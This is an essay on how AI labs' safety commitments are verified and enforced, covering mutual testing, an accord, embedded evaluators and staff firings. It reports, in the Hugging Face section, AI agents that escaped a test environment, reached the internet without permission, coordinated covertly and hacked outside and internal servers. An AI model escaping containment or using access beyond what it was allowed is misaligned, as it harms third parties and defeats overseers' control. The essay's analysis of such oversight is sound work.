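In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. They published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more questions but also made up more answers.

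This was verification, since neither lab had to take the other's word for the results. Each was also about to publish findings on the other, which probably gave both a reason to be fair. But the labs tested models already on sale, and neither had made a promise that the tests could have shown it was breaking.

The exchange continued despite a commercial dispute. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude that same August, it said safety evaluations could go on. Keohane would expect members of a regime to link such issues, but these two labs kept commercial access separate from safety testing. That protected the tests, but it also meant neither lab was using them as leverage.

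### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit security flaws. The dates below come from Sabin (2026), *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, and Booth (2026), *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed, and what | What followed |
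|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI failed to act on the warning |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an unusually automated attack | It reported the attack to the police without knowing who was behind it |
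| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible | It shut down the research model that had done most of the hacking |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators published their accounts | OpenAI conceded that it could have responded earlier |

According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Hugging Face found and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own testing. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI's agents were still breaking into part of OpenAI's own cloud.

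A duty to report incidents would probably not have produced a report in June, because the staff who saw the alert didn't think it was serious enough to stop the test. Hugging Face, the victim, was the better monitor, but it could only notice what happened on its own servers. No other company could have known in May and June that the agents were misusing a message board inside OpenAI's network.

OpenAI then allowed an outside investigation by two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had six days on site, as InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports, and found that roughly 700 agents had worked together although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. The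 visit was short, but it meant that OpenAI's rivals had an account written by outsiders five weeks after OpenAI's admission.

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. One company's disclosure seems to have either made it easier for others to disclose or prompted them to check their own records. Keohane would count either effect as a gain from sharing information, though no agreement required the disclosures.

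The incident also tested OpenAI's older pledge to pause development if risk reached the level its safety policy defines as "critical", and to stay paused until it had better controls. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the agents might have crossed that level, and that OpenAI had not confirmed whether they had. OpenAI held back some work, including the release of its Astra model. Outsiders can't tell whether it was keeping its pledge or only being careful, because OpenAI decides for itself when the pledge applies.

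### From a petition to an accord

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, employees of the leading labs published the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. Its signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. They asked for the tools to slow development in the future and didn't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken with many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. Signing therefore required very little of the labs, and the statement is better evidence of what employees worry about than of what their employers would give up.

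On 12 September, Amodei went further and called for AI development to slow down. Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that in January Amodei had still thought this impossible, because authoritarian governments would carry on. In his September essay, he said he had changed his mind because AI was now speeding up AI development and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of agents might do. He proposed that labs first admit embedded evaluators and then coordinate within democratic countries, and that governments finally seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did.

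Puel calls this the first time a lab had bound itself without waiting for the others, but considers the measures modest. They do little to restrain a lab, since it can host many evaluators and still develop models as fast as before. They make more sense as a first move, because Anthropic offered to be monitored before asking other labs to hold back. If the others had ignored the offer, Anthropic would have lost some secrecy but not its competitive position.

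On 29 September, Trump signed the accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. Its four commitments cover internal controls, staff with the power to oversee models, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of each company's board to review the results. Duball notes that nobody announced a means of enforcing them. Trump expected the companies to enforce them. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying, "They're really going to be policing each other." But an auditor who reports to a company's own board tells its rivals nothing, so it isn't clear how the companies would police each other.

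The companies were already taking or had previously promised some of these steps, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). If all six companies comply, much of what they do will be what they had already chosen to do, which is the problem Downs and his colleagues identified in treaties.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published those it had agreed with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The last column applies Keohane's test of whether others can identify a violation.

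| Deadline | Commitment | Could an outsider identify a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Hardly, since a company can rename a team it already has |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if the company has to name the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes, though a vague roadmap would pass |
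| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only through the auditor |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet and check the company's compliance | No, because the company only has to try |

Stan adds that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The dates are still an improvement, because on 1 January anyone will be able to ask six companies to name their auditors, and a refusal will suggest that the company has not kept its pledge.

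OpenAI had meanwhile moved toward limits on development itself. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise the limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Four days later, Kaplan offered to collaborate but objected to using perplexity as the measure. Nobody has committed to a limit yet, but if Fearon is right that parties bargain hard only over deals they expect to hold, this public argument over the measure is more encouraging than the quick agreement at the White House.

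### Evaluators inside the labs

Amodei wants embedded evaluators to check whether a lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the usual external tests, run shortly before release, could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has a stake in the argument because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, but the dates support its case. One of the two models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a pre-release test would not have covered it.

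Anthropic has moved quickly on its promise. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) appeared six days after Amodei's essay. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. In October, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. SecureBio was also working as an evaluator, and Anthropic was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Hugging Face has been the victim of another lab's agents, so it would have an unusually good reason to inspect Anthropic carefully.

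How much the public learns from such a team depends on what the team may publish. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six METR evaluators and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. But in the assessment METR published three weeks later, Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information, which could stop readers from checking the evidence for the conclusions. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether METR's findings depended on what was removed.

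METR's access has already exposed one gap between what a lab knew and what it told the public. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

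METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Nobody could have learned this by counting Anthropic's chips or reading its public report. The discrepancy is small, and the public sentence wasn't false. But more than two months passed between the report and the correction, and METR could only describe the discrepancy.

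Critics doubt that METR can restrain Anthropic at all. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that also hosts lab staff. SE Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants.

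The objection that METR is too close to Anthropic matters most when METR's findings are reassuring. A friendly evaluator's criticism is more believable than its praise, and METR did publish a finding that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. INPO's inspectors could turn to a federal regulator with the power to shut down a reactor, but if Anthropic sent a METR team home, the team could only tell the public that it had left.

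Financial interests could also make the evaluators less independent. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially. Accenture earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it has some interest in the industry's good reputation. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Until there are, six labs could each admit "embedded evaluators" and mean something different by the term.

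### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator learns much of what it knows from a lab's employees, who need clear rules about what they may tell it. Ten days after the accord, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides.

OpenAI said it fired the three researchers for a "breach of trust." It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," but gave no further details. Korbak wrote that the company told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to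 keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

The public record doesn't settle who is right. A lab has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and the researchers may have misjudged what they could share. Or OpenAI may have used a confidentiality rule against staff who had become inconvenient. In either case, OpenAI employees now have a reason to say less when an evaluator approaches them. The researchers wrote that they feared this effect, and urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside monitors.

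Labs could reduce the problem by writing a list of what staff may tell an evaluator and giving the evaluator a copy. Employees who kept to the list would be safe, and if a lab fired one anyway, the evaluator could recognize the breach. Without such a list, an evaluator may have the same computer access as an employee but still be unable to talk to staff as freely as an employee can.

### Who made a lab pay

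Reputation restrains a lab only if somebody treats the lab worse after it breaks a commitment. Amodei claims that recruits, and sometimes customers and the media, reward the more careful company. There is little evidence that anyone punishes a lab for a breach. There is no public sign that customers left OpenAI in large numbers over the Hugging Face incident, and chatbot subscribers have little reason to leave, since the hack did not affect them.

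Rival labs didn't punish OpenAI either. Amodei wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss the incident as one company's failure, and that every frontier lab should act as though it had happened to them. Nuclear reactor owners took much the same view after Three Mile Island. This attitude is sensible for labs that had similar incidents of their own, but it leaves the offender unpunished.

Staff had more at stake, and some tried to act. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees' concerns about the security of its models went unheeded for months before the hack. Other staff signed the petition, which did not name any company.

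Investors have so far reacted mainly through lawyers. Anthropic's share prospectus warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of real-world harm from agents that err or escape control. A company selling shares has to be careful about such statements, so the prospectus may be more candid than a safety pledge. It shows that Anthropic expects misbehaving agents to cost money, but not that investors would pay less for shares in a lab that broke its commitments.

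Courts and governments have done the most. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents. A class action against OpenAI claims that the hack violated California's computer fraud law and that the agents' autonomy is no excuse. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly within the month, because agents of both companies had left their test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that European law exempts research of this kind, so the Commission may have no power to punish the conduct.

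All of these actions respond to a computer intrusion rather than a broken promise. Neither Google's late report nor OpenAI's silence about its critical threshold led to a penalty. A lab looking at this record would conclude that it should avoid harming outsiders who can sue, and that it can interpret its own pledges loosely.

OpenAI did make sacrifices. Besides delaying Astra, it halted the rollout of another model on 28 September, the day before the accord. Altman said the company had to be able to make confident claims about safety "so that people don't have a bunch of anxiety." His remark suggests that public opinion matters to OpenAI even when it hasn't lost customers. OpenAI may also have been worried about the model or the lawsuits, either of which would have led to the same decision.

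### How much future the labs expect

The labs meet Keohane's requirement of repeated dealings among a few parties about as well as any industry could. Between July and December 2026, the same half-dozen companies disclosed incidents, answered one another's essays, signed an accord and agreed on dates. But repeated dealings restrain the labs only if they expect to keep dealing with one another, and some forecasters think a decisive change is close.

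The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its forecasters all think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial, deliberate slowdown.

The earlier condition for honesty shows how much this matters. Suppose two labs check on each other every month, have payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, and, leaving aside any chance that their dealings end, value next month at 99 percent of this one. If they expect to compete indefinitely, a 1 percent chance of detection each month is enough to deter cheating. If they accept the forecast and think their dealings will end when AI reaches that level, the chance of an ending is roughly 3 to 7 percent a month, and the chance of detection needed rises to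 between 4 and 9 percent.

That is still low, so a short horizon wouldn't ruin the agreement by itself. The danger is in what the labs expect to happen at the end, especially if they think whoever is ahead will then win a decisive prize. On the day of the accord, Trump described the contest with China as this kind of race, with no second place. Amodei worries instead that a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, which would hurt the leading lab along with everybody else.

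The labs' conduct doesn't show whether they expect the race to end in 2027 or continue well beyond it. OpenAI has signed a seven-year contract for computing power, and Anthropic is asking investors to value it on decades of future profits. Companies that were sure the race would end in 2027 would have less reason to do either, but a lab could also want the computing power and the money in order to win by then.

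### Companies and countries outside the accord

The accord includes Nvidia, which makes the chips, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign it. They are two of the cloud hosts best placed to notice how much computing power the signatories use.

Chinese developers are a bigger gap. Several of them release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculates that the best of these, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the lag in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

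If the American labs stopped improving their models and the Chinese developers kept their pace, the gap would close by spring. This simple estimate may exaggerate how quickly the Chinese developers would catch up, because followers often advance by learning from the leader and would have less to learn during a pause. The American labs also have stronger unreleased models. Even so, a pause meant to give safety researchers a year would need some answer to competitors who are three months behind.

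The ways American labs can pressure one another don't work on an open-weight developer. Such a developer doesn't rent chips from rivals who can cancel the contract, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The incident hotline between the United States and China would let one government warn the other, but Trump showed little interest in going further, saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

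### The sceptics and the labs' reply

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, argues that labs worried about moving too fast can slow down on their own. On this view, a company that asks for limits on everyone is really asking for protection from competitors. Sacks had already accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, in which a company shapes its industry's rules for its own benefit.

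The labs reply that a company that slows down alone gives up customers and influence while the risk continues elsewhere. Experts whom Nolan consulted agree, and add that outsiders couldn't verify a slowdown that a lab merely announced. But Sacks has some support from 2026, when OpenAI delayed one model and halted another without any agreement, and was still among the leaders in November. Labs can evidently pause for a few weeks and stay competitive, but they haven't shown that they could do so for a year.

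Karpf grants that Amodei may be sincere and agrees with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. They disagree less than the title of Karpf's essay suggests. In his second essay, Amodei outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits on AI that improves itself. He also concedes that a safety-minded lab has more influence when it leads the field, but that it speeds the field up by leading.

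Amodei responds to accusations of regulatory capture by saying that Anthropic has called for regulation for years despite them, and has given up revenue and part of its lead for its principles. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are better evidence against capture than his assurances, because the company accepted them before any rule required its competitors to do the same. They could still become a barrier to entry if they were required. Anthropic can plan to spend $1 billion on evaluation over five years, but a new company that had to spend even a tenth of that might never train its first frontier model.
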